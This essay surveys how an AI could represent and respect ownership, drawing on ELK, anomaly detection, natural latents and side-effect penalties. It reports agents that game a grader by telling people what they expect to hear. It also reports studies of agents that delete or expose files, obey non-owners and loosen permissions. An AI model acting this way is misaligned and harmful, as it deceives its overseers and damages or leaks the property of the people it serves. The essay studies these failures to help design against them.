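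One theorem concerns a grader whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the person grading a household robot assumes that every white mug on the left-hand shelf is the host's, even when it is the guest's. The robot earns the most reward by saying "the host's" about each of these mugs. The theorem states that in such a case, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions gives the grader's answer instead of its own.

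Another theorem covers a grader who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that imitates the grader. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining the network's internals.

Friedl and colleagues leave out the translation problem by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Their result implies that solving this problem would not be enough for property. Even if a robot had exactly our concept of Ann's diamond, including its boundaries and owner, training on correct answers could still leave it telling people what they expect to hear.

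The theorems do suggest one advantage for ownership, although the paper doesn't mention it. Developers can't directly reward answers about things they can't observe. A camera can't show who owns a diamond, but a receipt or a register often can, so people can check more of a robot's answers about ownership than they could from its footage alone.

The paper also considers the harder case, where a variable corresponds to nothing in one's world model and it is unclear what answering honestly about it would mean. Work on natural latents aims to identify conditions that guarantee two models share a variable.

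### An identical diamond

Suppose that between two frames of video, a thief replaces Ann's diamond with another that is identical down to the position of every atom. The human simulator will output that the diamond is safe, because anyone watching would think so. The direct translator's answer depends on the predictor.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, contrasts two predictors. The simpler one has lasting objects, including the diamond, as basic items. The more complex one contains only physics, so the diamond staying in place appears as a complicated result of light reflecting from a stable pattern of atoms.

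If the predictor has a basic item for Ann's diamond, the direct translator should say that the diamond has gone, because that item is now in the thief's bag. If the predictor has only atoms, a search through the points of space finds a diamond on the pedestal, and the translator says yes. That is true of *a* diamond, but Ann was asking about hers. To give her the answer she wants, the translator would have to follow the original atoms from the pedestal to the bag, which means that "Ann's diamond" has to depend on the history of the scene as well as its present state. (The follow-up doesn't put the question to the two reporters; these answers are inferences from how it describes the predictors.)

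The Alignment Research Center suggests an approach that doesn't require the AI to recognise diamonds. The first step is to find the normal reason the diamond keeps appearing on camera, which is that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. The second is to check, for each new plan, whether the predicted picture has the same explanation. The swap fails this test even when the copy is perfect. Atoms in a crystal normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, but in the swap somebody designed an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind. According to the follow-up, if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, it is plausible to define whatever happened as "not stealing the diamond".

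This comes close to a persistence condition for a model that has no diamonds in it. But the test can't detect a change of owner, just as a physical model of the guest's bicycle couldn't. It would also raise an alarm if a clerk swapped a banknote in the vault for an identical one, even though the owner would have lost nothing.

The test can also treat unusual but permitted handling as theft, depending on the threshold the designers choose. Suppose that when the picture stays the same, nobody has touched the diamond in 98% of cases, Ann's jeweller has cleaned it and put it back between frames in 1.5%, and a thief has left a copy in 0.5%. The designers can't label the cases, but they set a threshold they believe is higher than the share of thefts. The AI then trusts a reason for the unchanged picture only if every explanation that omits it leaves more than that share of cases unexplained. A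 threshold of 2% would therefore exclude the jeweller's cleaning along with the theft.

With a tolerance of 1%, the AI can leave out the thief and still explain 99.5% of the cases, so it distrusts swaps. Without the jeweller it could explain at most 98.5%, so it accepts the cleaning. With a tolerance of 2%, it can leave out both and still explain 98%, so the jeweller sets off the alarm too. (The figures are invented, but the rule is the one in the follow-up's simplest case.)

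A more serious worry in the follow-up is that an AI may need to do something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the test might flag a clever defence against a robber as abnormal, just as it would flag tampering. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond's presence causes both the camera image and the plate reading when a defence succeeds, but not when a robber tampers with the sensors. The AI could look for the common cause of both readings and protect it. However, a perfect copy of the diamond might defeat this remedy, because a single object on the pedestal would again cause both readings.

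All of it depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which the Center was still looking for when it published the follow-up.

### Does every case need an answer?

A more general argument is that no automatic procedure could find human concepts inside a machine without information about what people value. Suppose a procedure starts from cases that people can judge with certainty, never returns yes when the true answer is no, and always gets at least one new case right. Its designers can add the new case to the examples and run it again. If this process never stalls, it will eventually answer every question about the concept, including very strange ones.

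In strange cases, people often adjust the concept to suit their purposes, as they did with landownership when aeroplanes arrived. A paragliding event might separate licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, then have to place a highly experienced visitor from abroad who has no local licence. If every licensed pilot so far was experienced and every unlicensed one a beginner, the examples don't show where the visitor belongs. The organisers have to consider why they drew the distinction. A procedure that always got such cases right would need information about their reasons, even though it had learned only from factual answers.

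The rule against damaging what belongs to others raises the same difficulty. Suppose a machine replaced Ann's diamond and her dog with exact mirror images, molecule by molecule. The diamond would be as good as before, but the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. To know that it had damaged only the dog, the machine would have to know what Ann values about each.

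The argument is a puzzle rather than a proof. Repeating a procedure can't create information. If the first examples settle a case, one careful inference from them would settle it, and if they don't, each new round treats a guess as an established answer. Errors also build up. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of avoiding a mistake, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without one would be about 37%.

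The best reply is that a reporter could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the AI could choose only plans for which the answer to "Is Ann's diamond safe?" is a clear yes. Nobody would then have to decide whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom is still the same one. In the corridor, the robot would mark the middle cell as unclear and work only in the other two, which protects Ann better than multiplying by 0.496.

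But the reporter has to recognise which cases are unclear. A person who didn't know that molecules can be left- or right-handed would look at the mirrored dog and confidently say it was well. Treating everything unfamiliar as unclear would flag the mirrored dog, but it would also stop the robot from carrying the dog into an unfamiliar room. The designer has to specify which differences matter, and the answer is different for a dog than for a diamond.

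Avoiding unclear cases also works only while the AI has a clearly permitted option. If a fire breaks out in the vault, the AI can leave Ann's diamond where it is, where it could burn, or open the door to a stranger who offers to carry it out. Neither option is clearly permitted, though the AI could ask Ann if it had an hour to spare.

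## When is such a translation guaranteed to exist?

De Blanc's search always returns some map between the two corridors, possibly a bad one, and a reporter trained on labelled answers always assigns some meaning to "Ann's diamond". But neither method gives a reason to believe that the new model contains what the old rule was about. A theorem from 2025 gives such a reason for some concepts. Ownership can come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, but only if we look at the right parts of the world.

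### Models that agree about everything we can see

Two models can make the same predictions and still be very different inside. In *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, Johannesson (2022) summarises the strong version of the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis as the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it and isn't just a rewording of it.

The last condition excludes rivals that differ from our theory only in wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine noted that anyone can make a harmless rival to a theory by respelling one of its terms throughout or by translating it from English into German. A rival would be troubling if no reinterpretation of its terms could turn it into our theory. Quine called it an open question whether a complete theory of the world would have such a rival.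 A robot whose model differed from ours only in wording would need a dictionary to apply the property rule, but if no dictionary were possible, the rule might have nothing to refer to in the robot's model.

Quine's best-known example is about what words refer to. If someone says a sentence in an unfamiliar language when a rabbit runs past, we could translate it as "there's a rabbit" or as "there are undetached rabbit parts". Quine's general method produces such alternatives with a proxy function, which replaces each object with another and adjusts every predicate to compensate. For instance, it could replace each physical object with all the rest of space and time. "The bicycle is in the hall" would then be about everything except the bicycle, but would be true in exactly the same circumstances.

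This kind of difference would not harm the guest. A robot that represented the bicycle as a gap in the rest of the universe could still leave it against the wall, and the proxy function would be the translation that a designer needs.

Undetached parts cause more trouble because they affect counting. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2007) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that if "rabbit" applies to every undetached part of a rabbit, and "ear" to every undetached part of an ear, then something is both a rabbit and an ear. By the same reasoning, a spoke would be a bicycle, and a guest with one bicycle would own many. Williams sets out detailed rules of interpretation to see whether they can answer such objections. If they can, a good enough dictionary could handle this difference too.

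### What two observations have in common

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what would guarantee that a translation exists. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same surroundings. Here, Alice can stand for a person and Bob for a robot. They make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, but each explains those observations with their own latent variables. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. She wants this to hold for any latent Bob might use that fully explains how the two observations are related.

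A latent fully explains the relationship between two observations if they are independent once we know its value. This condition is called mediation. Suppose somebody rolls a loaded die in two batches of 500 rolls. The first batch helps us predict the second only because both depend on the die's bias. If we already knew the bias, the first batch wouldn't help us predict the second.

Alice's latent must also meet a condition called redundancy, which means that each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the observations are small patches of a photograph of a bike, and each patch reveals the bike's colour.

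A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container comes close to satisfying them. We can measure it in any reasonably large region, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the details of one region from those of a distant one.

By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent is enough because Alice can read its value from either observation, which means the two observations share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain the value too.

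No weaker condition would guarantee a translation. Bob could use the first observation itself as his latent, because it trivially accounts for everything it shares with the second. He could equally use the second. Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever he chooses, so it must be possible to work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Few concepts satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

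H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observations, taking whichever observation leaves more. The mediation error is the information that the observations still share once we know Bob's latent. For someone who knows Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

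The bound has a factor of 2 because each observation has its own redundancy error. If the two errors differ, their sum gives a tighter bound than twice the larger one. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post by another writer, proves the theorem again in a few lines of information theory, without the original proof's diagrams.

### A bicycle in March and in April

None of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is about ownership, but one suggests why a solid object might qualify as a natural latent. The example is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. Over some period, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest changes so much that its starting value no longer matters. The part that stays the same should be approximately a natural latent between the initial and final states, because it can be determined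 from either one and the two share almost no other information.

A bicycle left in the hall for a month is roughly like the Markov chain example. Its frame size, gears and the scratch on its crossbar are the same on 1 April as on 1 March. The temperature of its metal has changed many times, so the March temperature is little help in predicting the April one. Any model that explains why the later bicycle resembles the earlier one must therefore contain the frame size, gears and scratch in some form, even if it models masses and forces and has no item for bicycles. This application to bicycles is an inference from the Markov chain example.

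How much stays the same depends on how long we wait. Over an hour, the height of the saddle doesn't change. Over a month it may, and after twenty years of repairs there may be no original parts left. Each interval can have a different natural latent, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them the guest owns. The Roman jurist Alfenus thought a ship survived the replacement of all its planks, but another community could count it as a new ship without making a mathematical error.

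Somebody also has to choose the observations. In the photograph, each patch reveals the bike's colour only because it shows part of the bike. A patch of wallpaper would not reveal the colour, so whoever chose the patches had already decided roughly where the bike ends. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide up what they observe, which is a large assumption for individuation. We could avoid drawing a line around the bike by comparing the whole hall in March with the whole hall in April, but then the part that stays the same would include the wallpaper.

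### Who owns the strip?

Ownership can also come close to being a natural latent, even where nothing in the ground corresponds to it. Suppose a strip of lawn between two houses belongs to either Nora or Omar, with equal odds. The land register always names the true owner. A fence runs along one edge of the strip, so that the strip looks like part of one garden or the other, and 1% of the time it is on the wrong edge. (This example and its figures are not from Wentworth and Lorell.) The four possible cases have these probabilities:

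| | The fence puts the strip in Nora's garden | The fence puts the strip in Omar's garden |
|---|---|---|
| The register names Nora | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| The register names Omar | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Before looking at anything, we have one bit of uncertainty about the owner. Reading the register removes all of it. Seeing only the fence leaves

H(0.01) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Now take any robot whose model fully explains the link between the register and the fence, so that its mediation error is zero. By the theorem, the robot's latent fixes the owner to within

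0 + 2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.16 bits.

Adding the two redundancy errors separately, zero for the register and 0.08 bits for the fence, reduces the bound to 0.08 bits. The bound can't be any lower, because a robot could use the fence's position as its latent, which would explain the link completely and leave exactly 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the owner.

If the robot can model why registers and fences usually agree, whatever it uses to do so contains nearly all the information about who owns the strip, even if the robot has no word for "owner".

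Suppose the robot instead has two soil samples, one from each side of the strip. They are alike because the same clay lies under both gardens, and a robot that represents the clay can fully explain the resemblance. But neither sample contains any information about the owner, so each leaves a full bit of uncertainty about who the owner is. The bound is then two bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty before the robot took any samples. The soil samples alone therefore don't guarantee that the robot represents the owner.

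The edge of the strip is a fiat boundary, so a better soil test would not find it. But people record such boundaries, build fences along them and mow up to them, and a model that explains these records and habits can recover the boundary.

This works only if the records and habits follow ownership closely. Suppose nobody has registered the strip, and the only clues are the fence and who mows the grass. Each matches the true owner 70% of the time, independently of the other. Each clue then leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so again there is no useful guarantee. The fence and the mowing agree with each other only 58% of the time:

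0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

A robot that treated them as unrelated would miss only about 0.02 bits of shared information, so it would have little reason to develop a concept of the owner. Informal arrangements between neighbours, such as the hedge that nobody minds, may be closer to this case than to the registered strip.

As Wentworth and Lorell point out, a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires a fact that both observations reveal with certainty and that accounts for everything they share. The fence and the mowing reveal no such fact, because either can be misleading.

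Records can also share a mistake. Suppose an old map shows the wrong owner for 1% of strips, and both the registrar and the fence builder copied it. The register and the fence now always agree. A robot that represents the owner shown on the map can explain this agreement perfectly, but it is wrong about who owns those 1% of strips. More records would not help if they all came from the same map.

A small average uncertainty can hide serious doubt about particular cases. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, finds the median result, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Most of this comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the median could easily be heads or tails. Similarly, if a robot's uncertainty averages 0.08 bits, it could have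 a 1% chance of being wrong about each strip. Or it could be certain about 92 strips in every 100 and completely uncertain about the other eight, which might well be the ones that neighbours argue about.

### A broken proof and its replacement

The theorem applies to latents whose value each observation nearly fixes, which Wentworth and Lorell call deterministic natural latents. Many quantities don't meet this condition. Someone who has seen one batch of coin flips learns little more about the coin's bias from a second batch, but neither batch fixes the bias exactly. They call a latent like this a stochastic natural latent. In introducing the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that an earlier paper used the stochastic kind, which gave a weaker guarantee with an "ugly and confusing caveat".

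*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, posted in August 2025, claimed to prove that whenever the looser (stochastic) kind of latent exists, the stricter (deterministic) kind does too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but the flaw made it less clear how widely the theorem applies.

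A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux*. He wrote it with help from language models in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The proof shows that if the errors of a stochastic natural latent add up to some total, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1,771 times as much. To guarantee a total error below 0.1 bits, a designer would have to start with a total below about 0.00006 bits. Commenters on the post report that the constant has since come down to 96, which would allow a starting total of about 0.001 bits. They also report that the constant can't be lower than about 1.95, and that a version of the proof covers more than two observations.

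One commenter worried that an AI might have proved something other than the intended statement. Another replied that they had written their own formal version of the conjecture before the post appeared, and that the proof also works for that version. This makes the result more credible, but Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, so the proof gives little insight into why the result is true. A commenter who was trying to strengthen the result doubted that it was especially important for the wider research programme.

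The result may still help researchers analyse data. According to the August 2025 post, they can test for stochastic natural latents fairly easily by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. They can then compute what the three have in common. For the strip, the variables might be the register, the fence and a property tax bill. Finding such a group would show that the three share something, but a person would still have to recognise it as ownership.

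### Knowing that the variable is there

The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. They may disagree about other things, so a robot with unusual beliefs about distant galaxies could still qualify. But a household robot that has never encountered a land register makes no predictions about one, so the theorem doesn't let us use the register to connect its model with ours. If a very capable robot predicts the locations of fences better than we do, its probabilities differ from ours, and the theorem as stated no longer applies.

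Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't provide a method for finding the variable. Suppose Bob's model stores the register encrypted with a published key, and decrypting it takes a separate private key. The encrypted text and the published key together determine every owner's name, so no uncertainty remains in the sense the theorem measures. But no one could read the names in practice without the private key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to natural latents.

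They also give an informal reason to expect something better than a scrambled register. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. A system that can pass only a little information from one observation to its prediction of the other might therefore tend to store the natural latent and little else. For the strip, it would need to keep only one bit, recording whether the owner is Nora or Omar. The parking robot had a similar reason to keep a single record for Helen's car.

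A search for natural latents would also find many that have nothing to do with property, such as the temperature of each radiator or the clay under each garden. A designer could prefer latents that hold over large parts of the world, like the features that cats share, which show up wherever there are cats. That might help the designer find the general concept of ownership, which affects people's behaviour almost everywhere. It is less helpful for finding a claim to one strip of lawn, which may show up only in a register and a fence.

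### Two white cups

Suppose the guest and the host own identical white cups that stand side by side on a shelf. Each cup keeps its shape from one day to the next, so a robot that can explain why today's shelf looks like yesterday's probably represents both. It may still have no information about which cup is the guest's. In that case, even examining the cups atom by atom would leave the robot with the same one bit of uncertainty about who owns which.

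A record may help less with the cups than it did with the strip of land, because the land register identifies a place and the strip stays there. A receipt in the guest's suitcase for one white cup shows that the guest owns one of the two cups, but not which one.

People's behavior could link the guest to a particular cup. Suppose the robot sees the guest unpack a cup and put it on the left, and later hears the guest protest when the host picks it up. If the robot has kept track of the cup between these events, it can tell from either one which cup belongs to the guest, so the claim could be approximately a natural latent between them. But if someone rearranged the shelf while the robot was charging, the robot could no longer tell which cup the guest had unpacked, even though it still represented both cups correctly.

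## How could an AI respect ownership when the translation is incomplete?

A robot that has lost track of which white cup is the guest's still has to unload the dishwasher. Its designer can't make it wait for a complete translation of "the guest's cup", so the design has to work tolerably well with a partial one. Researchers have worked out parts of several such designs, mostly for other problems, so how each would treat owned things is largely an inference.

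### Checking plans against a list of things

The most direct design adds a separate layer of human-scale objects. The robot keeps its model of masses and forces for prediction, and a decoder converts each predicted scene into a list of items, such as "bicycle, guest's, in one piece, by the wall". Before the robot acts, a checker follows the list through each step of the plan and rejects the plan if an owned item goes missing, changes hands or stops working without its owner's agreement. Checking only the last step would miss cases where the robot uses the bicycle without permission and then returns it.

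The planning model doesn't have to contain bicycles, but the decoder must recognise them in scenes that the robot has only predicted. Its mistakes also do more harm than you would expect from their number. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 plans for clearing the hall, 400 of which would damage something of the guest's, and the checker misses 2% of those 400. Eight harmful plans then pass, along with 600 harmless ones. Picking at random from these 608 would cause damage about 1.3% of the time, but the robot picks the fastest. If the fastest way through the hall is over the guest's front wheel, the plan it picks is probably one of the eight harmful ones.

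Somebody also has to supply the layer's categories. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) warn that defining disruption by predefined features takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex and varied surroundings. They describe earlier work by Shun Zhang and colleagues in which an agent may change some features freely and can ask its supervisor about the others. For property, this suggests the robot should ask before it touches anything the decoder can't name, but it can't ask about an owned thing that the decoder has merged with something else.

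### Tags, registers and permissions

A sticker with the guest's name would show which of the two white cups belongs to the guest, because the sticker moves with the cup. A robot could also look up owners in land registers, file permissions and account records. Its concept of an object would only need to be good enough to match each record to the right part of the world, because the people who made the records have already done most of the individuating.

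Many things have no ownership record, and others have one that is out of date or covers the wrong unit. If the guest sells the bicycle over dinner, the tag will still have the guest's name on it. A tag on the frame also doesn't show who owns the front wheel.

Records are most complete inside computers, but AI agents still do damage there. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026, 158 of which involved confirmed harm. The count excludes cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action. Because the reports are complaints, they don't show how often this happens. The study attributes the misuse to limited information and insufficient control. Permissions help so little partly because they usually belong to an account. An agent running under Mira's account can delete whatever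 Mira can, so a record that correctly names her as the owner doesn't protect her files from the agent.

An agent also has to check who is giving it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records.

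Checking an ownership register is worth very little if the agent can also edit it, and some agents can. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reworded harmless requests to find out which wordings led computer-operating agents to behave harmfully. In one group of 41 rewordings (9.4%), agents responded to vague requests, such as making something accessible to the team, by loosening permissions or simplifying ownership across whole folders.

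### What can the owner still do?

A robot could instead protect owners' ability to use their things. The guest can't ride the bicycle without its front wheel, so a robot that preserved the guest's ability to ride would keep the wheel even if it didn't represent the wheel as part of the bicycle. The robot would need to know more about what people can do and want, but less about where one object ends and another begins.

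It grew out of measures of side effects, which penalise an agent for disturbing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a total reward at each step of

r − β·d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. In their measure, relative reachability, d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

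d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. If we ignore the time this takes, R is 1 when the agent can certainly get there and 0 when it can't. Suppose the hall has ten possible states, all reachable if the robot does nothing. Cutting up the bicycle makes six of them unreachable, so d is 0.6.

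The choice of baseline greatly affected how the agents behaved. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be irreversible. Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt, just before it falls and breaks, may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. A rule about ownership would prevent both more directly, because the agent has no right to take the customer's dinner or break someone else's vase.

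Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Nobody has to hold these goals. In small simulated worlds made of squares, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five tests, while an agent with no penalty failed three. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent doesn't profit from avoiding shutdown.

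Neither measure depends on who owns what. Cutting up the guest's bicycle gives a d of 0.6, and so does cutting up the host's own bicycle at his request. Both measures also concern what the *agent* can still do. If the robot locks the guest's bicycle in a cupboard and keeps the only key, it can still bring about every state of the hall that it could before. If we again ignore time, relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, even though the guest can no longer use the bicycle.

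*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent partly for how well others can expect to do. In one example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for a whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. An agent that gives some weight to the others would compare the effort of returning the tool with the delay that keeping it causes them. In one version, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also penalises only negative changes, but measures them at each step against what would happen if the agent did nothing.

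*Be Considerate* can give each person a separate weight, but ownership depends on both the person and the thing. A single weight for Ana can't make her wishes count for more than Ben's when the clay is at stake and for less when Ben's horse is.

### Whose control counts?

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure a bystander's control over what happens next by her empowerment, which is the information her actions carry about the future state. If she has four equally likely moves and each leads to a different state, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot freezes her in place, it is zero. Measures of reachability can miss a loss of empowerment. For example, if a robot took over her workshop door and opened it on its own schedule, she could still reach the room, but her actions would no longer decide when she got in.

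Yang and colleagues simulated grids of 25 squares with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its abilities and its goal. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. The figure was 96% when the assistant worked towards the user's inferred goal, possibly because it treated the bystander's movements as interference, and 27% when it tried to increase the user's control.

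They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's control. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint version increased her control in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

This is good evidence that helping one person can reduce another's control, at least in small artificial worlds, but control is a poor substitute for ownership. In some layouts the bystander starts out trapped behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box alone. That counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but the assistant has taken nothing of hers. A robot that locks a door also reduces a burglar's control without taking anything he owns. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and point out that there is no ground truth about whom to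 prioritise. In disputes over things there often is, because someone owns the thing, but an agent that protects interests would still have to find out who.

The design also does not protect owners from harmless use of their property, such as an all-night ride on the guest's bicycle, because in the morning the guest can still do everything they could do the evening before.

### Can statistics find the edge?

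A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the outside adds no information about the inside. A cell's membrane is the usual example. The researcher Andrew Critch has used the idea to define boundaries that an AI should respect, dividing the world into an inside V, a part of the boundary that acts outwards, A, a part that takes things in, P, and an environment, E. He measures infiltration by adding up, over time, the information

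I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

This quantity is the information that the environment's current state gives about the next state of V and A, beyond what the inside and the boundary already give. It is zero if the outside affects the inside only through the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which draws on Critch's work, suggests that an AI might use causal discovery to find the Markov blankets of beings that matter morally, working out from data what affects what.

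The approach is attractive because an AI could apply it without human categories, but a blanket around the guest leaves out the bicycle. Giving every object its own blanket produces far too many blankets. Physical influences travel through neighbouring space, so a thick enough shell around any region will screen it off for a moment, whether the region contains a cup, half a cup or a block of air. An organism stands out because it works to keep its inside different from its surroundings. Cups and gardens do not do this, and rain and worms cross a garden's surveyed boundary as easily as any other line in the soil.

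Moving objects are a further problem for Markov blankets. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports an objection about a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. If the model's variables describe small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of those regions, so it can't follow the grasshopper both ways. The guest's bicycle, which may go to the shops or to the station, would raise the same problem. It is uncertain whether Demski's objection still stands, since the post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (abramdemski, 2023) is now marked "no longer endorsed". A model could perhaps use variables that travel with the bicycle, but something would already have to be tracking the bicycle.

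The fit with organisms is disputed too. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they don't have stable blankets. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without time or feedback loops, whereas organisms change over time and have many feedback loops.

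### When a concept leaves its familiar range

The remaining design leaves the concept of ownership as it is and tries to detect when the concept stops working. The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. When the features stop occurring together, the label no longer fits well, which the primer calls model splintering. For example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went with it. A police AI that still used this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

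Ownership is a bundle of features that normally occur together. The guest's bicycle is normally the one the guest paid for, rides, has the key to and would complain about losing. A robot could track these features separately and treat a mismatch between them as a warning. If Casey paid for the bicycle but only Alexis rides it, the robot would leave it alone or ask whose it is. This requires a world model that hasn't compressed all the features into one variable.

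The robot may also have learned the wrong feature, as with Ann's diamond and the pedestal. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass, which may learn only to tell white from green. One remedy is to keep several hypotheses that fit the training equally well. *CoinRun* (2023) applies this idea to a game in which agents trained with a coin always at the right-hand end ran there even when the coin was elsewhere. A robot that considered both "in the guest's room" and "brought by the guest" as meanings of "the guest's" would notice that they classify the bicycle in the hall differently. This would not help if the correct hypothesis was missing from its list.

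Holding back can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if it does nothing. Asking works only if somebody has an answer. "As much of its meaning as possible" can also support two different choices. In the chicken farm case, the judges gave up the old maxim about the air and preserved the use of the land.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each design to cases from earlier sections. The entries are inferences.

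| Design | A ship with every plank replaced | Juice spilled into the sea | A copied file | A flight over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object layer | Protects the ship if the layer allows gradual repair | Drops the juice from the list and leaves the sea free | Finds nothing missing, unless it lists the contents as an item | Depends on how high the layer makes the plot |
| Records | Registration still names the owner | Has no entry for the juice | Permissions may not travel with the copy | A land register may give no height, but flight rules can |
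| Owner's interests | Protects the ship while the owner can still sail it | Counts the loss of one drink | Counts lost privacy or income, if the robot can predict it | Objects to low, frequent flights but may allow spying |
| Statistical boundaries | Finds a hull but not its owner | Finds no boundary after the spill | Finds no boundary around a pattern of bits | Finds no edge in the air |
| Splintering detector | Raises no alarm unless someone rebuilds the old planks into a second ship | Raises an alarm if the robot still lists the juice as owned | Raises an alarm when "having" and "losing" come apart | Raises an alarm at the first aeroplane, then needs an answer |

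Because the designs fail on different cases, a designer could use several at once and treat disagreement between them as a further warning. If the object layer shows nothing missing when a file is copied, but the robot predicts that the file's owner will lose income, the robot has a reason to ask. Statistical boundaries would add little unless the owned thing is alive.

### Whose filings are these?

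Suppose a robot is collecting scrap bronze for a sculptor in a shared workshop and finds a heap of filings under a neighbour's half-finished casting. The filings are not listed in any record. They may be waste, or the neighbour may be saving them to melt down again, which would make them part of her stock.

Current AI agents handle similar decisions badly. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, 100 of the rewordings (22.9%) emphasized a clean or tidy result, and agents responded by treating source files and backups as clutter.

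Let p be the probability that the filings are the neighbour's stock. Using them gains the sculptor 1, and costs the neighbour 10 if they are hers. Asking costs 0.2, for the interruption. Assume that she answers truthfully and refuses if the filings are hers. (All the figures are invented.) The expected values are:

- using the filings: 1 − 10p
- asking first: (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p
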